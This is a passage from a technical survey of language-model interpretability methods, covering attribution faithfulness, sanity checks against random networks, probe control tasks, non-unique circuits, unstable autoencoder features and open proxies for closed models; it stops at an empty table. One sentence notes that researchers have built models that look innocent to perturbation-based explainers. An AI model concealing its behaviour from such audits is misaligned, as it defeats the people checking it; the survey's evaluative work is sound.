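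Arora and colleagues tested the ranking on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions on four models. The ranking came first on the public leaderboard with a score of 5.6; the next entry scored 1.95. The score is the area under a curve showing how much of the original gap between two answers remains as more parts keep their normal values. If a small set of parts reproduced the gap exactly, the area would be about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the selected parts often favour the answer far more strongly than the whole model does, presumably because the method has left out parts that oppose it. The selected parts therefore help show what drives an answer, but they don't faithfully reproduce the model's behaviour.

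Arora and colleagues recognise that this measure has no upper limit, so they added another measure that counts how often the model still favours the right answer and gives more weight to small sets of parts. On that measure, the new method was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of part. Its ranking agreed with those of weaker gradient methods on attention heads but not on MLPs, so a gradient score that takes little compute may be more trustworthy for heads than for MLPs.

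They justify training on the test itself by citing a theorem that Bilodeau and colleagues published in 2024. The theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the change in output, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. It shows that such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to small changes around a given input. Shapley values have both properties. In the bridge example, S2's Shapley value of 2.05 is about five times the effect of deleting S2 from the user's passage. A method trained for a specific prediction can avoid this limit, but its success shows only that it learned to make that prediction. The ranking also applies to a whole dataset, so it would explain how a model handles questions like the one about the bridge, but not why it gave this answer.

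### Models trained to be explained

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that the problem lies in how the models were trained. They are a team at the company Guide Labs, and they set two conditions for a faithful explanation. The first, agreement, is that the predicted change in the output is within some tolerance ξ of the actual change:

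|actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

The second standard, validity, requires that training has prepared the model for the intervention. Most deletion tests on ordinary language models fail this standard, even when the predictions are accurate, because the model is extrapolating to a kind of text it was not trained to handle.

The team trained its model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked words, so a prompt with gaps resembles the model's training inputs. An investigator measures a word's importance by masking it and recording the change in the output. The model also has a layer that represents its final hidden state as a sum of contributions from labelled concepts and a remainder before it chooses a word. The score of each possible next word is an exact sum of these contributions, so the effect of removing one at that layer is known in advance. The concepts came from a library of more than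 33,000 that the team built by labelling the model's training text.

According to Madsen and colleagues, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The concept layer made training somewhat less efficient, but this effect didn't grow with scale in their experiments. They don't claim to explain every neuron or attention head. A concept labelled "sports" could also carry information about gender. The model would then respond to an edit exactly as predicted, even though the label was misleading.

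None of this helps someone who has to explain an existing model. They could train the model further on prompts with gaps, but Basu and Chakraborty object that testing the altered model shows how the original would behave if it understood such prompts, whereas an auditor needs to know about the model people actually use.

Training a model on inputs with gaps doesn't solve the problem of redundancy either. If Steerling-8B had the same log-odds as the model in the bridge example, its scores for masking S2 and S4 separately would be valid and exact, but their sum would still badly underestimate the effect of masking both. The explanation's predictions would then disagree with the model's behavior, unless the explanation were limited to masking one sentence at a time.

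## Whether the same explanation appears when the reasoning is absent

An explanation can pass a deletion test and still be weak evidence of how the model reasoned. Suppose a heatmap of the bridge prompt highlights the years 1948, 1952 and 1950, and this pattern appears in 90% of networks that compare dates. If it also appears in 80% of networks that don't, an investigator who was 50% confident that the model compares dates should be only 53% confident after seeing it. If it appears in only 10% of the others, that confidence should rise to 90%. The investigator can't learn how often the pattern appears without date comparison by studying this model alone, and has to run the same method on networks known not to compare dates.

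### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network lacks the reasoning and is the easiest such network to obtain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the check for image classifiers, where a saliency map shades each pixel by its importance to the answer. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back until every weight was random. In a second test, they trained a network to memorise images with shuffled labels. It was more than 95% accurate on those images but no better than guessing on new ones.

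Plain gradients changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works backwards through the network, gave almost the same map however much of the network was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a model. Integrated gradients was harder to judge. With several blocks of the network randomised, its map still showed the outline of a bird, and the pixels still ranked similarly by the size of their scores, ignoring sign. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. Integrated gradients multiplies a gradient by the input, so the shape of the input remains visible in the map even when the gradient is meaningless. Some relevance scores for language models contain a similar product and need the same check.

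A method may also fail the check because of the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put several objects in each image and trained networks to label only one of them. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained networks looked different from those for a random network. Similarly, the bridge passage would be a better test if it also gave the dates when a nearby tunnel was closed, because a method that merely highlights years would then highlight the wrong ones too.

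In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the check to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made three random versions of each. The first had the weights from before training. The second replaced each trained weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance, and the third did the same but kept the trained word vectors. A Llama model wrote descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature.

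On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the gap was wider for small models. The test could detect nonsense, because scores fell to near chance when every occurrence of a token got a fresh random vector. The autoencoders also reconstructed the hidden states of the random networks about as well as those of the trained one.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks in the entropy of the tokens that activated each feature. This entropy is zero for a feature that responds only to "closed" and three bits for one that responds equally to eight different tokens. It rose in later layers of the trained networks, but features in the random networks still responded to only one or a few tokens. Such features may describe a random network correctly, since a word's vector can remain recognisable after passing through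 random layers. But if a "closed" feature in the bridge run were of this kind, it would show only that the word was in the passage.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. Their restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.73 against 0.72 in a test of editing facts through features. One version let each feature's direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. This restriction is fairly loose, because a unit vector can meet it with a learned part of length 0.6, so good scores for this version don't show that random directions are enough.

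Their other experiment avoids this problem because they built the data from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

Some methods find less in random networks than in trained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in single entries of the hidden state and in small groups of them. Across three models, the average detection score was between 0.76 and 0.84 on trained versions and between 0.60 and 0.68 on random versions, where 0.5 is chance. An unsupervised search of the random networks returned one feature in 600 attempts, and it had unrelated tokens, including "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo".

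### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gathers failures of this kind from attribution, probing, sparse autoencoders and causal methods. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many locations in the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

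The paper deliberately repeats the mistake with a randomised BERT. It correlates many components of the hidden states with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences, and some of the correlations pass the usual 5% significance threshold. About one in twenty would pass even if the components were pure noise, and none pass after a routine correction for multiple comparisons.

The correction doesn't help when an effect is real but has nothing to do with training. In a trained BERT, probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech did so only at the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, a probe for the location of place names reached an R² of about 0.45 on the word vectors before any layer had processed them, and about 0.38 after a full stack of random layers.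 The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones. A probe's accuracy therefore reflects both what was already in the word vectors and what the network computed, and only the gain over a random network is evidence of what the network computed.

### Control tasks for probes

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the practice of comparing a probe's accuracy on real labels with its accuracy on arbitrary ones. In the main task, the probe predicted a word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from its hidden state in ELMo, an older model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared, so "bridge" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can get these tags right only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus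 the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could learn nearly any labelling of the words, so its 97.3% accuracy is the weakest evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

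*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its own method got 74.48% of the random tags right, although other tests had suggested that the method learns little by itself. Part of this success may come from the hidden state, because a hidden state that identifies the word makes any label attached to that word easy to look up. Selectivity is therefore best for comparing probes on the same hidden states.

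A control works better when it can exploit the shortcut an investigator is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when patched into another run. Hidden states from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The study therefore trained one set of control probes on labels shuffled among hidden states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat these controls, so position alone can't explain their scores. The average gap was 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

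### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even when a trained network clearly does the task, the evidence may fit more than one explanation of how it does so. Suppose the bridge model has one route that compares the dates in S2 and another that detects "closed" in S4, and that each route responds only to its own sentence. Switching off the keyword route leaves log-odds of 2.7 for "no", and switching off the date route leaves 2.6. An investigator looking for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, could report either route and show that it gives the right answer.

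*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example with two internal units that each copy the input, and an output that is on if either unit is on. Either unit alone reproduces the network's behaviour. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest one doesn't settle the matter, but a richer experiment does. If the input is off and the investigator forces the first unit on, the full network's output turns on, whereas a circuit containing only the second unit predicts that it stays off.

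In the bridge example, the investigator could run the passage with "open" in place of "closed" and force the keyword route to the values it had on the original passage. If the answer changes to "no", the date route can't be the whole explanation. This test is easy only because the two routes are already known. In a large network, finding interventions that separate the candidate explanations is hard.

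Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the candidate explanations in networks small enough to search. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently read as logic gates in 535.8 ways, which gives about 45,500 explanations across all the circuits.

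Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. An algorithm passes this test if copying the value of an intermediate step from one run to another always has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. They tried two algorithms for XOR. Both passed, and together they could be mapped onto the network in 159 ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, which gives some reason to hope that a language model with many tasks has fewer alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ drastically from language models, but they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished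 handwritten zeros from ones.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that the second kind of search can become uninformative. If the map between the algorithm's steps and the model's hidden states may take any form, then under fairly weak assumptions any model fits any algorithm perfectly. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, and a perfect fit is evidence only to the extent that the model encodes its steps linearly.

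Whether this matters depends on what someone wants from an explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations with different basic quantities and identical predictions, and that an explanation might need only to support prediction and control. That standard is reasonable for an engineer, but it isn't enough to support the claim that the model compared dates, because that claim is about the procedure the model used.

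### Features that depend on the random seed

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can lead to different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across runs with different starting numbers. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the hidden states, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

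Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with about 16,000 features each on GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring if another autoencoder had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to be rare and to respond to surface details such as fragments of words.

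The unstable features failed to reappear individually, but together they covered much the same region of the hidden states in every run, so they weren't simply noise. For example, one run might divide a region into "repairs" and "1950", and another might use "closed in 1950" and a second feature at right angles to it. Both pairs can describe the same hidden states. An investigator who finds "closed in 1950" should therefore train the autoencoder again before concluding that the model has such a unit.

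Feature descriptions also need to be generated more than once. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) had a language model describe one feature of Pythia-160M five times, using different samples of text. All five descriptions concerned formal or technical writing, but the correlation between the feature's real activations and those predicted from the description ranged from −0.316 to 0.707. A researcher who saw only one of these scores could have judged the description useless or good, depending on which score it was.

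### What Shapley values can't reveal

Attribution has its own version of the problem, in which models that behave differently receive identical scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which a journal published in 2024, prove the theorem that *Matryoshka Attribution* cites about complete and linear scores. As a formula, completeness is

Σ φ_j = f(x) − average of f(X)

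where φ_j is the score of input j, f(x) is the model's output, and the average runs over a baseline of reference inputs X. The theorem needs linearity only for models that add up a separate function of each input. In such a model, an input's score must depend on its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, as Shapley values do.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The input in question can vary continuously around its current value, or at least take many values.
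2. The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
3. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually are.

Suppose a user wants to decide from the score alone whether raising an input slightly would raise the output. Let sensitivity be the worst-case chance of recognising a model whose output rises, and specificity the worst-case chance of recognising one whose output falls. Then

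specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the score can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

Two models with a single input each show why. Let the current input be 0 and the baseline be 1. As the input increases from 0 to 1, the first model's output rises from 0 and then drops to −1, while the second's falls steadily from 0 to −1. Completeness gives the input a score of 0 − (−1) = 1 in both models, although a small increase from 0 raises the first output and lowers the second. Because the score depends on the output at the baseline, it doesn't answer the user's question about what happens near 0.

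This is a worst-case result, so the methods might have done better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test of whether an input mattered locally or which way to change it. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

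The same kind of ambiguity arises in the bridge passage, although the theorem doesn't apply directly to its sentences, which are either present or absent. S2 and S4 have Shapley values of 2.05 and 1.95. A model that added those amounts to −1.0 would have the same Shapley values, but deleting S2 would lower its log-odds by 2.05, compared with 0.4 in the bridge model. The user therefore can't tell from the Shapley values which of the two models they have.

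Most methods still recover the behaviour of a linear model, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. The user can also test the model directly by changing the input many times and recording the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this works when there is a limit on how fast the output can change. In their example with ten inputs, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect a dependence more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. For four sentences, sixteen runs cover every combination of deletions.

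The same explanation can also appear by design, since researchers have built models that look innocent to perturbation-based explainers.

### Testing an explanation against a rival

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Investigators would state which questions the explanation should answer, which forms it may take and how they measure its errors. They would then report how uncertain it is, compare it with a null model that lacks the mechanism, and list any other explanations that fit as well. For the comparison, they apply the same method to B null models and calculate

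p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 null models the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048.

Suppose a probe at layer 18 predicts whether a bridge was closed in the year in question, and the investigator takes this as a sign that the network compares dates. The probe may instead be detecting words such as "closed". To test this, the investigator trains the same probe on 20 randomised copies of the network, first with ordinary passages and then with matched ones. The matched passages have no sentence like S4, and each appears with two questions, one about a year during the repairs and one about a year just outside them, so the label can't be predicted from the passage alone.

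| Passages | Trained network | 20 random networks | Random networks at or above the trained one | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88% | 79% to 90% | 3 | 4/21 = 0.19 |
| Matched | 81% | 46% to 55% | 0 | 1/21 = 0.048 |

In these invented results, the 81% is evidence that the network computed something, but the higher figure of 88% is not. With 400 test passages, the standard error of the 81% is about 2 points, so the gap between it and the random networks' results is far too large to be due to chance in sampling. If the investigator had tried all 32 layers and kept the best result, they would have to do the same for each random network before comparing them.

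The probe still shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, the investigator could take the bridge passage without S4, where the log-odds are 2.7, and shift the hidden state along the probe's direction towards "open". Shifts of the same length in 20 random directions would serve as a control. If the first shift lowers the log-odds to 0.4 and the others leave them between 2.4 and 2.9, the probe's direction affects the answer. Random directions are a weak control, though, and the direction of a probe for the word "closed" would be a stricter one. Patching can also activate a route that the model doesn't normally use, so a large effect doesn't prove that the model used this route on the original prompt.

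*What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) applies most of these safeguards to a network that processes particle jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. It compares sparse autoencoders trained on the real network with others trained on an untrained copy and on shuffled hidden states. The usual quality measures didn't distinguish the real network's autoencoders from the others. The study therefore tests each feature for a causal effect, agreement with known physical quantities and replication across seeds, and it limits the expected share of false discoveries.

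These checks add work, but some null models, such as those made by rotating the hidden states at random or shuffling the labels, don't require retraining the language model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses, and calls comparison with a random network a low bar.

In the bridge example, passing the weight-randomisation test shows little, because the alternative to rule out is a trained network that relies on the keyword, and randomising weights can't produce one. An investigator could instead train a copy of the model on passages where a sentence like S4 always gives the answer and the dates are unreliable, then confirm that the copy ignores the dates. If the method still highlights 1948 and 1952 in the copy, the same highlights in the original are no reason to believe that the original model compared the dates.

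## Whether an open model can explain a closed one

Retraining a copy of a model, or even reading its hidden states, requires its weights. The companies behind the most widely used models keep the weights private, and some don't return log-probabilities either. Outsiders, including regulated firms that rent a model from a provider, often explain an open-weight model instead and hope that the explanation also applies to the closed one. Cost is another reason to use a proxy. LIME can require running a model on 1,000 altered versions of each prompt, and *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of explaining GPT-4o's answers to 50 prompts at more than $100.

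A proxy could plausibly work, because language models learn from much the same text and often give the same answers. *AttriBoT* (2024) takes a large model's response and has a smaller model from the same family score how probable it remains when parts of the context are removed. The small model doesn't need to be able to write the response itself, and its scores correlated highly with the large model's. But models in one family share an architecture and training data, and an open proxy for GPT-4o has to come from a different family.

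Suppose the bridge model is closed, and an open proxy also answers "no" with log-odds of 3.0 but ignores the dates. Deleting S4 lowers the proxy's log-odds to −1.0, and deleting any other sentence has no effect. An investigator who studied only the proxy would report that the closed model relied on S4. That explanation would be wrong even though the two models give the same answer with the same confidence, because deleting S4 lowers the closed model's log-odds by only 0.3, while deleting S2 lowers them by 0.4.

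### Agreement on answers and on sentences

Chlenski and colleagues, at Meta, measured how well models agree on both counts. They ran eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on 3,270 BoolQ prompts and deleted each sentence in turn, including those in the instructions and the question, for a total of 27,516 deletions per model. For each of the 55 pairs of models, they calculated the squared correlation, r², between the models' log-odds on the full prompts, and again between the changes that the deletions caused. An r² of 1 means that one model's values predict the other's exactly after rescaling, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

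The median r² was .718 for the answers and .451 for the deletions, and every pair of models had a higher r² for the answers. When single words were deleted instead of sentences, the medians were .719 for the answers and .168 for the deletions. The closely related Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B agreed most on the deletions, with an r² of .826.

For pairs of an open and a closed model, the medians were .669 and .404. In half of these pairs, the model counted as closed is a large Llama model whose weights are public but which the researchers used through an interface. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite are closed in the usual sense. All eleven models are well behind current ones.

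Random variation doesn't explain the low agreement on deletions. The researchers ran every model five times, and the results were consistent enough that any pair could have reached an r² of at least .913. Some of the agreement is trivial, because deleting the question moves almost any model away from the answer it gave. This alone accounts for an r² of about .175. Deletions of passage sentences are a cleaner test, and they gave a median r² of .404, compared with .017 when the researchers shuffled one model's effects among comparable sentences.

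Much of the models' agreement on log-odds comes from both getting the answers right, so comparing it with their agreement on deletion effects can exaggerate how much they disagree on the reasons. Chlenski and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that agreement on predictions "substantially overstates" agreement on behaviour, but the current version qualifies that claim for this reason. Suppose two models' log-odds scatter around +3 when the right answer is "true" and around −3 when it is "false", with a standard deviation of 1 and no relation between the two models' scatter. Over equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, r² is 0.81, though it is 0 among the "true" prompts alone. Agreement on deletion effects isn't inflated in this way, because each effect is a difference between two log-odds from the same prompt.

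| Prompts compared | Median r², answers | Median r², deletions |
|---|---|---|
| All | .718 | .451 |
| Right answer is "true" | .498 | .428 |
| Right answer is "false" | .407 | .429 |
| "True", and both models are right | .214 | .559 |
| "False", and both models are right | .197 | .508 |

Within one answer class the gap nearly disappears, and it reverses on prompts that both models get right. The reversal is partly a selection effect, because keeping only those prompts cuts off one side of the range of log-odds, which tends to lower their correlation. The deletion figures are more useful here. They lie between about .43 and .56 in every row of the table, so a proxy's deletion effects account for roughly half of the variation in another model's. This agreement is real but too weak to justify trusting a proxy on any one prompt.

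Agreement on answers is still a good way to choose a proxy, because it had a rank correlation of .94 with agreement on deletions across the 55 pairs.

Agreement was much lower when the researchers changed the instructions instead of the evidence. They gave the models ten alternative sets of instructions for ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed closely on the answers, with an r² of .840. But when the new instructions shifted their answers, the r² between the two models' shifts was only .095, and the average over all pairs of models was .092. A proxy, even one from the same company, would therefore be of little use for learning how an instruction affected a closed model.

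### Whether more access brought less validity

Attention weights gave the opposite pattern. Chlenski and colleagues averaged them over all heads and layers and found a median r² of .904 between two open models. But an open model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another model's response to deletions, with a median r² of .002. They call this an access-validity inversion, because attention requires access to a model's weights but was less informative about what the answer depended on than deletions, which anyone with log-probabilities can run.

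The comparison favours deletions because deletion effects are also the benchmark. According to the abstract, deletions capture these effects "by design". The comparison also puts attention at a disadvantage because attention weights can't be negative, while a deletion can raise or lower the log-odds. Suppose attention always picked out the decisive sentence, but that sentence supported "true" in half of the prompts and "false" in the other half. The correlation between attention and the signed effects would still be zero.

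An appendix repeats the test using the size of each effect and ignoring its direction. On this measure, attention explains .20 of the variation over all sentences and .12 to .14 over passage sentences, or .09 to .11 after allowing for sentence length. Rollout, a different way of combining the weights, explains only .02 over passage sentences. Attention is therefore a poor guide to which sentences matter, though a better one than the .002 result implies.

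These figures also compare one model's attention with another model's deletions. They could be low because attention reveals little about any model, or because the two models differ. If a model's attention matched its own deletion effects almost perfectly, it should predict another model's deletion effects about as well as the first model's deletion effects do, at around .4. The observed figure rules out a near-perfect match within one model, but a moderate match is still possible. Chlenski and colleagues conclude from a chart of four Qwen models in the appendices that attention predicts deletion effects unreliably, but they give no separate figures in the text for attention and deletions in the same model.

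Deleting a sentence shifts a model's final hidden state. For passage sentences, the size of that shift in an open model explained .425 of the variation in how strongly the deletions affected another model, about three times as much as attention did. Measuring the shift requires the open model's weights, so in this case more access produced better evidence. The study didn't test activation patching or sparse autoencoders, which would be needed to judge internal evidence in general. Its results are better read as evidence against attention heatmaps than against examining a model's internals.

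The high agreement on attention calls for caution, because a heatmap that looks the same in a model that answers well and one that answers badly is weak evidence of how either reached its answer. Qwen 2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, agreed poorly with all the others on answers and deletions, but it attended to the same tokens as the larger Qwen models.

### When Qwen explains GPT-4o

The medians don't reflect the large differences between prompts, so Chlenski and colleagues looked for a way to predict when a proxy would be reliable. They measured how strongly the proxy's answer depends on any one sentence of the passage. This measure, which they call support, is the largest drop in the log-odds of the proxy's own answer when one sentence is removed. An investigator can calculate it without querying the closed model.

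When the prompts are ranked by the support in Qwen 2.5-14B, the sentence that most influenced Qwen also most influenced GPT-4o on 82% of the top third, compared with 47% of the rest. On the top third, picking a sentence at random would succeed 29% of the time, and picking the one that shares the most words with the question would succeed 63% of the time. Much of Qwen's success is therefore on prompts where matching words would have been enough.

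The pattern held for all six models treated as closed. Qwen agreed with each of them on 76% to 86% of the top third of prompts and 43% to 53% of the rest. Two of the six agreed with each other on about 78% of the same top third, so Qwen predicted one of these models about as well as another of the six did. Ranking prompts by Qwen's confidence didn't help, because a model can be very confident without depending on any one sentence.

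The method works mainly for "true" answers, which made up more than 80% of the top third. Among prompts that Qwen answered "false", the match rate on the top third was only 53% to 68%. A BoolQ passage usually states a "true" answer in one sentence, while a "false" answer often depends on something the passage leaves out, which deleting text cannot reveal.

It also fails on the closed model's mistakes, which are often what an investigator most wants to explain. When the closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, the two models had the same top sentence in 40% to 49% of the top-third prompts, no better than on the other prompts. When both gave the same wrong answer, the rate was 66% to 80%, but an investigator has to know that the two share the mistake before relying on Qwen.

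The bridge question would be a poor candidate because S2 and S4 are each enough to establish the answer, "no". A proxy that behaved like the bridge model would therefore have a support of only 0.4. Without S4, its support would be 3.7, and the proxy would be more likely to name the right sentence for the shorter passage.

### Screening cheap proxies

Liu and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion. They used LIME and Shapley scores from cheap models to explain expensive ones on sentiment analysis, multiple-choice questions and short written answers. They screened each cheap model in two stages before using it as a proxy.

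The first stage tests the proxy on the task as a whole. The researchers fit one formula to the proxy and another to the target, then count how often each formula predicts the target's answers on altered prompts. For each prompt they calculate

d = q_proxy − 0.9 · q_own

where q_proxy and q_own are the two accuracies. If the target's own formula is right 90% of the time and the proxy's 84%, d is 0.84 − 0.81 = 0.03. They keep adding prompts until a 95% confidence interval for the average of d lies entirely above or below zero, up to a maximum of 50. A proxy passes only if the interval is above zero. Checking after every prompt makes a false pass more likely than the 95% suggests, but in their tests 98.9% of the passes were correct on average.

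In the second stage, the researchers compare the proxy's and the target's answers to each new prompt. If the answers differ, they discard the proxy's explanation and pay to generate one from the target.

Their headline saving of 90.5% for GPT-4o matches the average in their results when the best proxy runs on the investigator's own hardware, which they count as free. If the investigator pays for the proxy too, the average saving is about 87%. Screening still requires many queries to the target, so the method makes explaining a closed model cheaper but still requires access to it. On the sentiment and multiple-choice tasks, the researchers used GPT-4o's log-probabilities, which a comparison of log-odds also requires.

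On multiple-choice questions from five school subjects, LIME explanations from Qwen 2.5-7B predicted GPT-4o's answers with an average accuracy of 75.3%. This rose to 80.8% when only prompts on which the two models gave the same answer were kept, which is just over 90% of the 88.0% accuracy of GPT-4o's own explanations. The comparison may favor the proxy, because the 88.0% also covers prompts on which the models disagreed.

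Chemistry was the hardest subject, and it shows how much the second stage contributes:

| Source of the explanation | All prompts | Prompts with the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-0.5B | 49.5% | 69.4% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 58.6% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o itself | 80.4% | 80.4% |

After this screening, the tiny Qwen model scored within four points of a model fourteen times its size, a difference well within the margin of error. This suggests that much of the accuracy comes from the two models giving the same answer, not from a close match in what they depend on.

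Proxy explanations were also useful in practice. Liu and colleagues removed worked examples from GPT-4o's prompts, starting with the lowest-scoring, as long as its performance stayed above 90% of the original. On average across eight sets of questions, they could remove 60% of the examples using GPT-4o's own scores, 55% using a proxy's scores and 46% at random. The proxy's scores thus achieved about two-thirds of the improvement over random removal that GPT-4o's own scores did. They were also almost as good as GPT-4o's own at finding examples planted to mislead the model.

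### Whether the two studies conflict

The results are compatible, because the two studies measured different things. Chlenski and colleagues compared the size and direction of each effect, while Liu and colleagues asked only whether a formula predicts the right answer. The second test is much easier to pass. Here are three explanations that an investigator might borrow from proxies of the bridge model, with the number of the sixteen subsets for which each predicts the right answer:

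| Borrowed explanation | Log-odds of "no" | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence matters | 3.0 | 12 of 16 |
| Only S4 matters | −1.0 + 4.0·z₄ | 12 of 16 |
| S4 matters four times as much as S2 | −1.0 + 1.5·z₂ + 6.0·z₄ | 16 of 16 |

The last formula gets a perfect score, although S2 and S4 matter about equally in the target. The first gets 75% without identifying anything, because the model answers "no" for most subsets. An accuracy of 80% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the target's answer changed.

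The studies also used different prompts. Liu and colleagues discarded every prompt on which the models disagreed, and Chlenski and colleagues found that agreement on deletions rises when both models answer correctly. These results support checking that a proxy gives the same answer as the closed model before using its explanation, but they don't support taking precise scores from the proxy, especially for single words.

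Written reasoning transfers in a similar way. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a judge tried to predict a model's answers with and without a written chain of reasoning. Llama's reasoning raised the judge's exact-match score by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for other models' answers. About three-quarters of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama and presumably came from information about the question that would help anyone predict a sensible answer. So an explanation can transfer well between models without revealing much about either of them.

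Instead of using an existing model as a stand-in, an investigator can train a surrogate on the target's own responses, as Rezaee and colleagues did with GPT-4o mini. For a short passage, querying the target is simpler. Five runs give the effect of deleting each sentence of the bridge passage. The results may not hold later, since providers change their models. In tests by Chlenski and colleagues, Gemini gave identical results in all five repeat runs, but its deletion effects correlated at only .925 with those from about two months earlier.

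Once those runs exist, the proxy's deletion scores add nothing, but its hidden states might still be useful. Activation patching might suggest, for example, that the open proxy compares the repair dates. Neither study tested whether such a finding carries over to another model, and sparse autoencoder features can differ even between two training runs of the same model. But the finding would give the investigator a reason to try later repair dates on the closed model, with S4 removed. If the closed model's answer changes, that answer depends on the dates too, though the model may process them differently.

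## The engineering work behind each kind of explanation

An investigator who wants to know why the model answered "no" has to implement one of these methods in code. Much of the skill is noticing mistakes, because a program that reads the wrong token or skips a step usually still returns a plausible number.

The bridge passage is so short that most of the methods run on it in seconds. In practice, its four sentences might be part of an inspection report that makes the whole prompt 8,192 tokens long. Suppose the model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Llama-3.1-8B has these dimensions. At two bytes per number, the requirements are:

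| What the investigator needs | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
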